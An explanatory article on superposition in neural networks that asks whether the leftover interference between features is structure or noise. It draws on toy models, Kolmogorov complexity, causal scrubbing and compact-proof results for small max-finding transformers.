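# Is superposition noise in trained networks structure or randomness?

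## What is left over when a network's features have been identified?

In superposition, a trained neural network represents more features, or properties of its input, than it has dimensions. Because the features share dimensions, each one interferes slightly with the others. This interference complicates mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks from their internal numbers. Once an explanation has accounted for what each feature does, many small terms remain, and researchers disagree about what they are. Some expect a better explanation to account for them, while others suspect that they have no more pattern than random numbers.

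A neural network turns an input (such as text) into an output (such as a prediction of the next word) by passing lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. The activations change with every input, while the weights, which are arranged in matrices and set how strongly each entry in one list adds to each entry in the next, stay fixed after training. In a basic layer, every neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming activations, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are.

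### Features as directions

Some neurons respond to one recognisable property, such as the curve-detecting neurons in certain image models, but many respond to several unrelated inputs, and in language models neurons that respond to only one property seem to be rare. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) instead treats a feature as a direction in the space of activations, given by a list of numbers, one per dimension. When a feature is active with strength x, the network adds x times that list to its activations, and when several features are active their contributions add up. Early evidence came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that encode words in a language model. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives something close to "queen". What counts as a feature remains unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions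 and tentatively favoured defining features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. This depends on sparsity, meaning that any one input activates only a few of the features. For example, most text never mentions a given minor public figure, so a direction for that person can overlap with many others and seldom interfere with them.

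Elhage and colleagues tested superposition in very small networks. Each network received a list of made-up features, compressed it into fewer dimensions, and had to reconstruct it. With five features, two dimensions and dense inputs, the network kept the two most important features, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU kept only as many features as it had dimensions, whatever the sparsity.

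### The interference term

Suppose that feature i has a direction wᵢ of length 1 and is active with strength xᵢ. With m features in all, the activations are the sum

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ.

To find out how active feature i is, a later layer can take the dot product of h with wᵢ, which measures how far h extends along that direction. Since wᵢ · wᵢ = 1, the result is

wᵢ · h = xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ.

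The first term is the right answer. The sum is the interference term. Every other active feature adds to the readout in proportion to the overlap between its direction and wᵢ, so features with directions perpendicular to wᵢ add nothing. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a more general case, in which a network writes a feature along one direction and reads it along another. A clean readout in this case requires each reading direction to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' writing directions, but the writing directions themselves may overlap heavily.

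For example, the best arrangement of three features in two dimensions points them 120 degrees apart, at the corners of an equilateral triangle, so every pair has an overlap of cos 120° = −½.

| Features active at strength 1 | Readouts of features 1, 2, 3 | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, interference pushes the other two readouts below zero and the ReLU removes the error. When two are active, both come out at half strength, and when all three are active, their directions cancel and every readout is zero. How often these errors occur depends on sparsity. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, about one in twenty of the inputs with any active features has more than one. At 50%, more than half of them do.

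In the pentagon, neighbouring features sit 72 degrees apart and overlap by +0.31, so even a single active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active. A ReLU alone does not remove these positive errors. The trained networks learned a small negative bias, which cuts off weak readouts, and rescaled the directions to compensate.

Larger cases need statistics rather than trigonometry. The one-layer language model in Turner, Wu and Batson's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) has 4,096 features in 256 dimensions. Suppose that every feature's direction is random. To find how much two of them, wᵢ and wⱼ, typically overlap, we can rotate the space so that wᵢ lies along the first axis. The overlap is then the first coordinate of wⱼ. The squares of wⱼ's 256 coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/256. A typical overlap is therefore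 1/√256, or about 0.06, and it is as likely to be negative as positive.

If ten features are active at strength 1, the readout of an inactive feature collects ten such overlaps. Their signs are unrelated, so they partly cancel. Their squares add up to 10/256 on average, which gives a typical disturbance of √(10/256), or about 0.2. In general, k active features in d dimensions disturb a readout by about √(k/d). Vompa (2026) notes in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that the readout of an active feature is disturbed only by the other k − 1. In this example, that lowers the disturbance to 0.19.

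The disturbance is only 0.2 against a signal of 1, but it acts on 4,086 inactive features at once. If the disturbances follow a bell curve, about two dozen of those features will exceed 0.5 by chance and look active. With five active features instead of ten, the expected number of these false activations falls below one, and with two it is negligible. The bell curve is a reasonable assumption because it closely predicted the failure rate wherever failures were rare in Vompa's simulations, which include this combination of sizes.

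Training apparently cannot find an arrangement of features with much less overlap, on average, than a random one. The Welch bounds, a classical result that *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) applies to language-model features, set a minimum on the overlap among any set of unit vectors. For 4,096 unit vectors in 256 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap cannot fall below about 0.0605, and random directions already achieve 0.0625. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of finding features, reaches the same conclusion with its own measure of overlap. Training can change which features overlap with which, but it can hardly reduce the total below the random level if all the feature directions have the same length.

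That choice still matters a great deal, because the square root in √(k/d) depends on the signs being unrelated. If all ten overlaps had the same sign, they would add up to 10/16, or about 0.6, three times as much as with unrelated signs. Garg and colleagues required a readout to work for every possible combination of k active features, and proved that the number of dimensions must then grow roughly with k². Vompa fixed the combination in advance, drew the directions at random and required only a high probability of success, and growth in proportion to k was enough. Much of the difference arises because Garg and colleagues had to allow for overlaps that all have the same sign, while Vompa could rely on most of them cancelling.

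### Connections share dimensions too

An explanation of a network also has to include how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in another. Each feature is a direction that may involve many neurons, so no single weight gives this strength. Researchers calculate it by multiplying the direction along which the earlier feature writes by any weight matrices on the path, then taking the dot product with the direction along which the later feature reads. The result is the virtual weight between the two features, and a product of matrices gives all the virtual weights at once. In the toy networks, where a matrix W compresses the features and its transpose Wᵀ expands them again, the virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. Perfect reconstruction would need ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, but superposition replaces the zeros with small positive and negative numbers.

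A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) gives the general rule. It starts with ideal weights between the features of two layers, most of them zero. Compressing both layers into fewer dimensions compresses these weights too. The weight then recovered between two features, called a virtual weight, is its ideal value plus a contribution from every other ideal weight, multiplied by the overlap between the two source features and by the overlap between the two target features. If the ideal network has a connection of strength 1 from feature A to feature B, and directions overlap as in the 256-dimensional example, then another feature that overlaps with A by 1/16 gets a connection to B of strength 1/16, though the ideal network has none there. Its connection to a feature that overlaps with B by 1/16 changes by 1/256. Each stray contribution is small, but every virtual weight includes the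 sum of those from all the other real connections.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes the weights between features in superposition as "forced into superposition as well". The parameter counts in Turner and colleagues' model show why. The direct path from 4,096 input tokens (words or pieces of words) to 4,096 possible output tokens has about 16.8 million virtual weights, one for each input-output pair. The path consists of two matrices with a 256-dimensional space between them, and together these hold about 2.1 million adjustable numbers. Training cannot set every virtual weight independently with so few numbers, so fixing some of the weights determines the rest. Across the whole model, 2.9 million parameters expand into roughly 331 million virtual weights. Some of these are interference weights, which don't help the model and exist only because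 features share dimensions.

### Storing features and computing with them

The reconstruction networks only store and retrieve features. A layer can also compute in superposition, which means computing more nonlinear functions of sparse inputs than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues gave an early example with the absolute value function. One neuron can compute ReLU(x) and another ReLU(−x), and the two add up to |x|, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features exactly. They gave a network 40 neurons and 100 features. Once the features were sparse enough, single neurons took on pieces of several features, and the network still approximated the absolute value usefully.

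*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a theoretical network that receives a list of yes-or-no features and must report, for each pair, whether both are on. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, or 4,950 neurons for 100 features. The paper's method instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and sets its bias to −1, so that the neuron fires only when at least two features in its subset are on. To check a pair, the readout averages the neurons whose subsets contain both features. Other features in those subsets sometimes make a neuron fire by accident, which causes interference. Averaging reduces this interference because the other features differ from neuron to neuron, and the number of neurons required grows much more slowly than the number of pairs. The paper also proves that a sufficiently wide layer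 with purely random input weights supports a readout of the same pairs, so random weights can be useful.

A network can compute far fewer features in superposition than it can represent. In principle, n neurons can represent a number of features exponential in n, but Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for tasks like the pairwise one, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. This limit exists because specifying which functions to compute takes information, and a layer of n neurons has only about n² weights to store it. Errors also build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues had to add error-correcting layers to keep their deep networks accurate.

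### Noise in a deterministic network

In these networks, the same input always produces the same activations, and so the same interference. The overlap between two features in a trained network is a fixed number. Yet the interference resembles noise in that it pushes readouts up and down by small amounts. When features are sparse and only weakly correlated, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) treats it as unstructured noise, roughly uncorrelated with the feature it disturbs.

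The leftover interference between features can also make a network easier to attack. Elhage and colleagues used the overlaps between features in their toy networks to construct adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that cause large errors. An attacker who knows the overlaps can change many features slightly, each in the direction that disturbs the target, so that the effects add up instead of cancelling. The networks' vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

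The idea that this noise can be separated from a signal goes back to the same 2022 paper, in which Elhage and colleagues conjectured that networks trained in practice are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The larger network would represent the same features but have enough neurons to give each its own, so it would have no interference. The real network would be a compressed version of it, and the leftover would be damage from the compression. If so, a good explanation would describe the larger network and could ignore the damage.

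They proposed this as a hypothesis based on tiny networks and synthetic data, and said it was very unclear what would generalise. The conjecture also leaves open what the noise is like. In many of their toy networks it had an obvious pattern. The directions settled into opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, and a simple geometric rule gave the overlaps within each shape. They suspected that this regularity came at least partly from the toy set-up. Olah and colleagues later trained similar networks on far sparser inputs, with each feature active about once in a thousand examples, and found no clean geometry, although the interference weights stayed below some upper limit. "Noise" in the conjecture therefore means any departure from the larger network, patterned or not. That the departures have no pattern is a separate claim, which requires a definition of "random" that can apply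 to fixed numbers.

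## What could it mean to call fixed weights random?

A trained network's weights are fixed, so they can't be random in the sense of being unpredictable, like a coin toss. Researchers who describe the leftover as noise usually mean at least one of five other things.

| Label | Claim about the leftover | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Incompressible | No description is shorter than the list of numbers | Look for a shorter description |
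| Statistically random | The numbers resemble draws from a simple distribution and are unrelated to the signal | Compare their distribution, arrangement and correlations with those of real draws |
| Replaceable | Fresh random numbers would do just as well | Swap some in and measure the network's behaviour (the random replacement test) |
| Unhelpful | The numbers do not lower the loss | Remove them and measure the loss |
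| Run-specific | Another training run would produce different numbers | Train again from a different random start and compare |

Noise in a network can fit some of these five descriptions without fitting the others. They are easy to confuse because static on a phone line fits all five.

### Descriptions shorter than the list

The strictest claim comes from algorithmic information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity of a list is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints it. A list of a million copies of 0.1 has low complexity because a one-line loop can print it. A list is incompressible if no program much shorter than the list can print it.

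Nearly all lists are incompressible. There are 2ⁿ lists of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than n − 20 bits. Each program prints at most one list, so fewer than one list in a million can shrink by more than 20 bits.

However, no one can prove that a particular long list is incompressible. Suppose someone could prove that a certain list needs more than a billion bits. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one showing that some list needs more than a billion bits, and print that list. The program would be far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the proof. This result is Chaitin's incompleteness theorem. A single pattern refutes incompressibility, but without a proof, a failed search supports it only as far as the search went. A "structureless" leftover is normally one in which researchers have looked for structure and found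 none.

Failing to find structure in a matrix proves little about whether it has any, as a pseudorandom matrix shows. A few lines of code and a 32-bit seed (the starting number that fixes a generator's output) can fill a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with numbers that follow a bell curve. Stored at 32 bits each, the numbers take up 32 million bits. If the generator is good, standard statistical tests will not distinguish the matrix from a real random draw. The matrix is statistically random but very compressible, because the code and seed can reproduce it. Someone who had only the matrix would almost certainly call it structureless.

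Strictly speaking, the weights of most toy networks are compressible. Their training data also come from a generator, so a page of code and a seed or two can reproduce every weight, including the leftover. This doesn't explain the weights, because using that short description means training the network again. Virtual weights are compressible for a simpler reason. In Turner and colleagues' language model, the two matrices behind the direct path hold one-eighth as many numbers as the table of virtual weights they produce, so they give a shorter description of the table without requiring any understanding of it.

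A useful description has to reduce the work needed to figure out the network's behaviour. In Filan's podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross, who studies proofs about neural networks, explains that he tries to compress the record of running the network on every input, rather than find the shortest description of the network. By this standard, a description can be larger than the network and still count as compression. A set of features that outnumber the network's dimensions takes more space to write down, but if only a few are active on each input, there is less to follow.

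Statistical tests can also miss an obvious pattern. If someone sorts the million bell-curve numbers from smallest to largest and writes them back into the matrix row by row, the histogram stays the same. A proper comparison with random draws has to cover how the numbers are arranged and what multiplying the matrices together produces. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a mild case of this in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The entries of its leftover matrices looked close to a bell curve, but the matrices produced larger errors when combined than fresh random draws did.

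### Random origins and fresh draws

A network can learn numbers that were drawn at random. Suppose each training label includes an extra term m·x, where x is one of the inputs and m is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. If the experimenter draws a new m for every example, the best guess for the extra term is always zero, and the error is unavoidable. But if the experimenter draws m once and freezes it, a single example with a nonzero x reveals m if the rest of the label is known, and the term is perfectly predictable from then on. The same is true of a frozen matrix, except that there are more entries to learn. One toy model of compressed computation contains such a matrix, which adds a little of every input to every label. We therefore can't tell from the matrix's random origin whether it acts as noise for the network.

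Random weights inside a network can matter in the same way. In Hänni and colleagues' wide layer, the input weights are statistically random by construction, but the readout of feature pairs has to match the particular draw. Redrawing the weights while keeping the old readout ruins the answers, but if the experimenter also builds a new readout, the network should work about as well as before.

The result of a random replacement test therefore depends on which values the experimenter redraws and which stay fixed. Passing is evidence that the exact values don't matter for the behaviour tested, but they may still have a pattern. For example, weights in ascending order would pass if the feature they belong to were never active.

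Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduces a similar test that replaces activations instead of weights. A researcher writes a hypothesis about which parts of the network compute which intermediate results. If a part supposedly doesn't matter for a behaviour, the algorithm replaces its activations with those from a randomly chosen input. If a part supposedly computes whether a number is greater than 3, the algorithm replaces its activations with those from a random input for which the answer is the same. It makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

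Redwood Research prefers real activations to zeros or averages because the rest of the network may rely on the usual range of a part's activations, even when they carry no relevant information about the input. For example, if interference adds about 0.2 to a readout on every input, training may produce a bias that subtracts 0.2. Setting the interference to zero would leave every readout about 0.2 too low. Interference from a different input would avoid this error because it also adds about 0.2.

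Resampling can also expose hidden coordination. Suppose one part of a network introduces an error and another part cancels it exactly. If the algorithm draws the two parts' activations from different inputs, their errors no longer cancel, and the typical combined error rises from zero to √2 times the typical size of either error alone. But causal scrubbing doesn't change the weights, so a successful scrub is evidence about the information in the activations. The weights that produce them could still be highly regular.

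### Interference that helps

Olah and colleagues give two definitions of interference weights. Under the first, interference is the difference between the observed virtual weights and those that training would find if it could set each virtual weight separately. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it does not raise the loss. The definitions can disagree. If a connection should have strength 1 and superposition has shrunk it to 0.8, the missing 0.2 is interference under the first definition. Under the second, the connection is not interference, because removing it raises the loss.

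Unhelpful weights can have an obvious pattern. In the pentagon, the unwanted overlaps between features take only two values, +0.31 and −0.81. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also provides direct evidence that some interference does harm. It rebuilt Olah and colleagues' toy model, ranked its virtual weights by a learned measure of importance, and set the low-ranked ones to zero. The filtered network had a lower loss than the original.

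Overlap can also help when features are correlated. Suppose two features always appear together at strength 1, and their directions are 60 degrees apart. If each direction has squared length s, the readout of either feature is s from itself plus s/2 from the other. Setting s = 2/3 makes the readout exactly 1. Without the virtual weight between the two features, the readout would fall to 2/3. The overlap therefore gives the right answer with shorter directions than the network would need without it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* calls this constructive interference and reports it in both synthetic data and internet text, especially when the network had few dimensions and training penalised large weights.

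A weight that is useless for one task can also be necessary for another. In Filan's interview, Gross separates small noise that does nothing in the network from noise that is a side effect of other circuits (groups of connected components that carry out a computation). Further training might suppress the first kind, but researchers can't simply set the second kind to zero, because the components that produce it do something important elsewhere.

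### Differences between training runs

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data rarely end with the same weights. Comparing the raw weights overstates the difference, because rotating all the feature directions in a toy network together changes the entries of W but not the virtual weights in WᵀW. It is therefore better to compare the virtual weights.

Even then, the answer depends on the level of detail. Five equally important features can sit around a pentagon in 12 orders. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, two networks will have the same pairs of neighbouring features only one time in 12, but the overall set of overlaps will be the same every time.

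Olah and colleagues compared two toy networks that differed only in their random seeds, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The real weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The researchers had stopped training these networks early because this better matched the patterns they had seen in a language model. In a fully trained pair, the real weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights were more structured but still did not agree.

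An arrangement can change from run to run without being statistically random. Suppose that a network assigns each of 60 features to four of its 40 neurons. If it did so purely at random, about 76 of the 1,770 pairs of features would share two or more neurons. Now suppose that training spaces the assignments so that no pair shares more than one. Many assignments meet this condition, so each run can settle on its own, but a simple count of shared neurons distinguishes all of them from random ones. (Whether trained networks really space their features like this is an empirical question.)

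Conversely, the same random numbers can appear in separately trained networks. If the training data include a fixed random matrix, every network trained on those data can learn its entries. Agreement between runs is therefore evidence of a common cause, but that cause may itself be arbitrary.

### Where researchers stand

The main positions on interference conflict less than their wording suggests, because they concern different claims.

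Olah and colleagues call interference weights "essentially noise" and write that the model doesn't "want to have them". They mean that the weights are unhelpful, in that they raise the loss or at least don't lower it, and that they would disappear if training could adjust every virtual weight. A footnote adds the caveats that features are often impure, which can make some interference weights very slightly useful, and that unrestricted training might also change the features or add new connections. Their comparison of two seeds also supports the run-specific claim. Their argument doesn't require the weights to be statistically random, and the structure that appeared with longer training suggests that they are not.

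Gross and colleagues come closest to claiming incompressibility. They used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. Such a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, so its bound on the error can become enormous over successive matrices even when the error in the real network stays small. They speculate that in many cases "there is no short human-interpretable description" of why the errors stay small. This could still be true even if the weights themselves came from a short seed.

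Gross gives Filan the example of random vectors in a space with many dimensions, which are almost always nearly perpendicular. The obvious way to confirm this for a particular set of 4,096 vectors is to check all 8.4 million or so pairs. Someone who chose the vectors by a suitable rule could instead derive a limit on their overlap from the rule. On this view, there is no such shortcut for reasoning about the leftover, though it can still be statistically unusual, as it was in their own transformer.

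*Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) argues most directly against the run-specific claim. Gong and colleagues searched two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, for pairs of features whose directions overlap but whose meanings seem unrelated. Interventions based on the patterns common to both models also shifted the predictions of much larger Llama and Gemma models. They conclude that interference is not "purely stochastic" and reflects some shared organisation. However, the less obvious relations in meaning they looked for explained only a minority of the recurring patterns. Much of the interference they describe is therefore repeatable but unexplained, which is broadly consistent with Gross and colleagues' speculation.

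It is harder to reconcile with Olah and colleagues' two networks, but the features in that toy comparison were uncorrelated and interchangeable, so nothing in the data favoured one arrangement of overlaps over another. Features in real text are correlated and not interchangeable, and two language models could end up with similar overlaps because they learned from similar text.

Turner and colleagues include unhelpfulness in their definition of interference weights. They mainly dispute the idea that everything else must be an irreducible mess. Far too many helpful weights remained in their language model for anyone to read, and they suspect the cause is their choice of basis, the set of units between which they measured connections. They used individual tokens and features, but the model may work with broader categories, such as languages or parts of speech.

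Suppose, for example, that 100 words fall into five classes, and that the connection between two words depends only on their classes. A word-by-word table of these connections has 10,000 entries, while a class-by-class table has 25, plus a list that assigns each word to its class. Before anyone has identified the classes, the full table may look disordered.

However, the length of the description has to include the basis. Any 100 by 100 matrix, even a random one, reduces to 100 numbers on a diagonal if the analyst can choose one basis for its inputs and another for its outputs. Specifying those two bases takes another 9,900 numbers, which brings the total back to 10,000. A new basis reveals structure only if describing it takes less information than it saves. Turner and colleagues have not yet found a basis that makes their model sparse, so their view that the mess is compressible remains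 a conjecture.

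## Does the leftover in a fully analysed small transformer behave like random numbers?

Nobody yet knows how much of a language model's leftover is structure that researchers have missed. A network with a known algorithm makes a better test case, because it should contain less undiscovered structure. Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that find the largest of four numbers. They could describe the algorithm almost completely, but the small terms left over made their shortest proofs about the networks fail. They called this problem "compounding structureless noise". They also compared the leftover in one network with real random draws, and the two did not quite match.

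### The network and its algorithm

Each network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds. They trained each one on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. On average, the networks output the correct number for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

The networks are transformers with a single attention layer and no ReLU. Every number has an embedding, a learned list of 32 values. The network compares the embedding of the last number in the sequence (the query) with the embedding of each of the four numbers (the keys), which gives four attention scores. Softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to 1. The network uses the results as weights to average information from the four numbers, and the average determines a score, or logit,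 for each of the 64 possible answers. The network outputs the answer with the highest logit.

The model's algorithm is to attend more to larger numbers and copy what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 adds about 1.24 to its attention score, so 57 gets about e^1.24, or 3.4, times as much weight as 56. The copying is reliable for numbers above about 6. Failures below that rarely matter, because only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers below 7. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Setting the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

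### Using proofs to grade an explanation

To find out how much this explanation covers, Gross and colleagues tried to turn it into a proof that a network's accuracy is at least some number b. Their proofs have two parts. One is a program that reads the network's weights and calculates b. The other is a general argument, written once, that b can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever weights the program receives. (The argument treats the network's arithmetic as exact and leaves rounding errors to future work.)

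The length of a proof is roughly the amount of calculation the program does. The researchers measured it in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications, and by how fast the work grows with the size of the network and its input. A compact proof takes much less calculation than running the network on every input. The tightness of a proof is b divided by the true accuracy.

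Even someone who doesn't understand the network can shorten a proof of its accuracy by accepting a looser bound. Gross explained to Filan on the podcast AXRP that running the network on half the inputs can prove an accuracy of about 50%. An explanation should allow a better bound for the same amount of work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging mechanistic explanations, presents compact proofs as a method for grading any of them, since more accurate explanations give tighter bounds and simpler ones give shorter proofs.

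Ordinary ablations, such as the swaps in causal scrubbing, give typical or neutral values to the parts of a network that an explanation ignores. A proof amounts to a pessimal ablation, which gives those parts their worst possible values. Suppose the explained part of a network puts the right answer ahead by 13 logits. If we can prove that the unexplained parts change this lead by at most 5, the answer must be right. If we can only prove a bound of 20, we have to count the answer as wrong, even if the real change is 1.

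This makes proofs much more demanding than ordinary ablations. Gross compared the task to explaining how a person grows. A complete account must describe the processes of growth and also show that no molecule in the body acts like a lethal poison.

### Shorter proofs, weaker bounds

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on every network. Four of these strategies show the main trend. In the table, v is the number of possible tokens (64), d is the width of the network (32) and k is the length of the sequence (4). The bounds are averages over the 151 networks.

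| Proof | How the work grows | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Quadratic attention | As above, but only vd for the attention scores | 2²¹ | 0.316 |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. The cubic proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average, so if the network is right whenever the smaller numbers are all the same, it must also be right when they are mixed. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. Gross said the only insight this step needs is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token.

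That modest insight cuts the work by a factor of about four million, and the saving grows with sequence length. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took under two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4%.

The sub-cubic proof uses more of the explanation. Because attention rises with the size of a number, the proof can group together all the sequences in which the other numbers are well below the maximum, and assume the worst case for what those numbers are. It also bounds different paths through the network separately. The quadratic attention proof also avoids calculating the full table of attention scores. At this size, that saves almost no computation because other parts of the proof take most of it, but in principle the saving grows with the network.

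The networks are the same in every row, so the bounds fall because of the assumptions each proof requires. Treating two parts separately weakens the bound when the parts vary together. Suppose one term is either +10 or −10, depending on the last number in the sequence, and another term is always its opposite. Their sum is always zero, but a proof that takes the worst case of each term separately gives −20. Gross and colleagues reduced this kind of error by moving the average behaviour of one term into the other before taking the worst cases, so that only the deviations from the average had to be bounded separately. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound drops from 0.702 to 0.349.

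### The attention circuit

The fall from 0.702 to 0.316 comes from the attention scores. If we ignore position, these scores form a 64 by 64 table with a row for each query and a column for each key. The table is the product of four matrices: the query embeddings, a query matrix, a key matrix and the key embeddings.

According to the explanation, the score depends only on the key, so all the rows should be the same. Such a table has rank one, meaning it is the product of a single column and a single row. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, and the singular value of each piece measures its size. In the attention table, the largest singular value is about 7,800 on average and the second largest is about 13, so one rank-one piece accounts for almost the whole table.

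A short proof has to use this fact without multiplying out the four matrices, so Gross and colleagues split each one. They removed the two largest rank-one pieces from each embedding matrix and the largest rank-one piece from each of the query and key matrices. Expanding the product then gives 36 terms. Of these, 35 contain at least one removed piece and take little compute to calculate exactly. The leftover is the remaining term, the product of the four residual matrices.

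In the one network the researchers examined closely, the entries of each residual matrix roughly followed a bell curve, and the matrices still looked like noise after SVD. Their product is also small. Adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax, so the effect on attention depends on the spread, the largest difference between two entries in the same row. The leftover's spread is 1.85 in this network and averages 1.99 across all 151. Raising a number by 1 adds about 7 on the same scale, before the network divides its scores by √32. The leftover can therefore shift attention by only about a quarter as much as changing a number by 1.

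However, the proof has to establish that the spread is small, and the cheaper methods give much larger limits.

| Method | Limit on the spread | Equivalent change in a number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of them and bound the row differences | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Find the largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
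| Bound the row differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four matrices | 2,732 | 400 |

The largest singular value of a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector. For the four residual matrices, these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, so their product can stretch a vector by at most about 30. Multiplying by √2, the length of a vector that compares two entries, gives the limit of 43. The actual product stretches vectors by at most 7.6, because the directions that successive matrices stretch most do not line up. A proof that treats each matrix separately cannot account for this.

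The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, takes even less computation. But the limit it gives has to allow for each matrix doing all its stretching in one direction, with these directions perfectly aligned. That limit is useless here because the largest and smallest possible inputs are only 63 apart. In a February 2024 talk, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross wrote "How???" next to the true value of 1.85 on a slide comparing several of these limits.

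In such a small network, anyone can settle the question by multiplying out the matrices. Gross told Filan that this wouldn't take too much computation in a large model either. But if there are nonlinear steps between the matrices, there is no single product to calculate. A proof then has to cover all the ways those steps might interact, which can take as much work as running the model on every input.

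### How typical and worst-case errors diverge

Worst-case limits grow quickly, as the earlier example of 4,096 random feature directions in 256 dimensions illustrates. (These figures are calculated for an imaginary network, not measured.) Ten active features typically disturb the readout of an inactive feature by about 0.2. The largest overlap between any two directions is likely to be about 0.32. A proof that establishes only that no overlap exceeds 0.32 must allow for ten overlaps of that size with the same sign, which add up to 3.2.

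Suppose four layers in a row each add a disturbance like this. If the disturbances are unrelated, they partly cancel, and their typical total is √4 × 0.2 = 0.4, still well below the signal of 1. The worst-case total is 4 × 3.2 = 12.8. The worst case is therefore 16 times the typical case after one layer and 32 times after four, even if later layers do not amplify earlier errors.

Similar arithmetic works for the real transformer. Multiplying the Frobenius norms of the four residual matrices gives 1,932, the largest norm their product could have. If the matrices were random, each of the three multiplications would shrink the result by a factor of about √32 relative to this limit, because every entry would be a sum of 32 terms with unrelated signs. That is a combined factor of about 181, so the expected norm is 1,932/181, or about 11, and the actual norm is about 12.

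This estimate largely answers the question on Gross's slide. The leftover stays small because most of its terms cancel, as they would in almost any random draw of the same size. By this estimate, the cancellation needs no remarkable coincidence, although Gross suggested to Filan that subtle "coincidences of random numbers" might keep the noise terms from growing. The hard part is proving, without doing the multiplication, that these particular matrices behave like a typical draw.

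### Replacing the leftover with random numbers

Gross and colleagues also replaced the entries of the four residual matrices with random values, multiplied the matrices and measured the spread of the result, using a sample of 100. They chose the random values either by shuffling the existing entries or by drawing from a normal distribution. Both methods gave an average spread of 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13 or 0.14. The real spread of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher.

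Shuffling changes only the positions of the numbers, so the excess must come from how they are arranged. By this test, the leftover is not statistically random.

The leftover differs clearly but modestly from random numbers. The real spread is 41% greater than the random average, and both are tiny compared with the main attention pattern. The usual odds for a four-standard-deviation result, about one in 30,000, don't apply exactly, because the largest difference in a table does not follow a bell curve.

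The comparison covers only one network, but the sizes of the matrices suggest that other networks would give a similar result. Averaged over all 151 networks, the product of the four Frobenius norms is about 1,888, so random matrices would give a leftover with a norm of about 10. The actual norm averages 13.1, with a standard deviation of 1.9 between networks. The typical leftover is therefore about a quarter larger than random matrices would produce, although in some networks it may be no larger.

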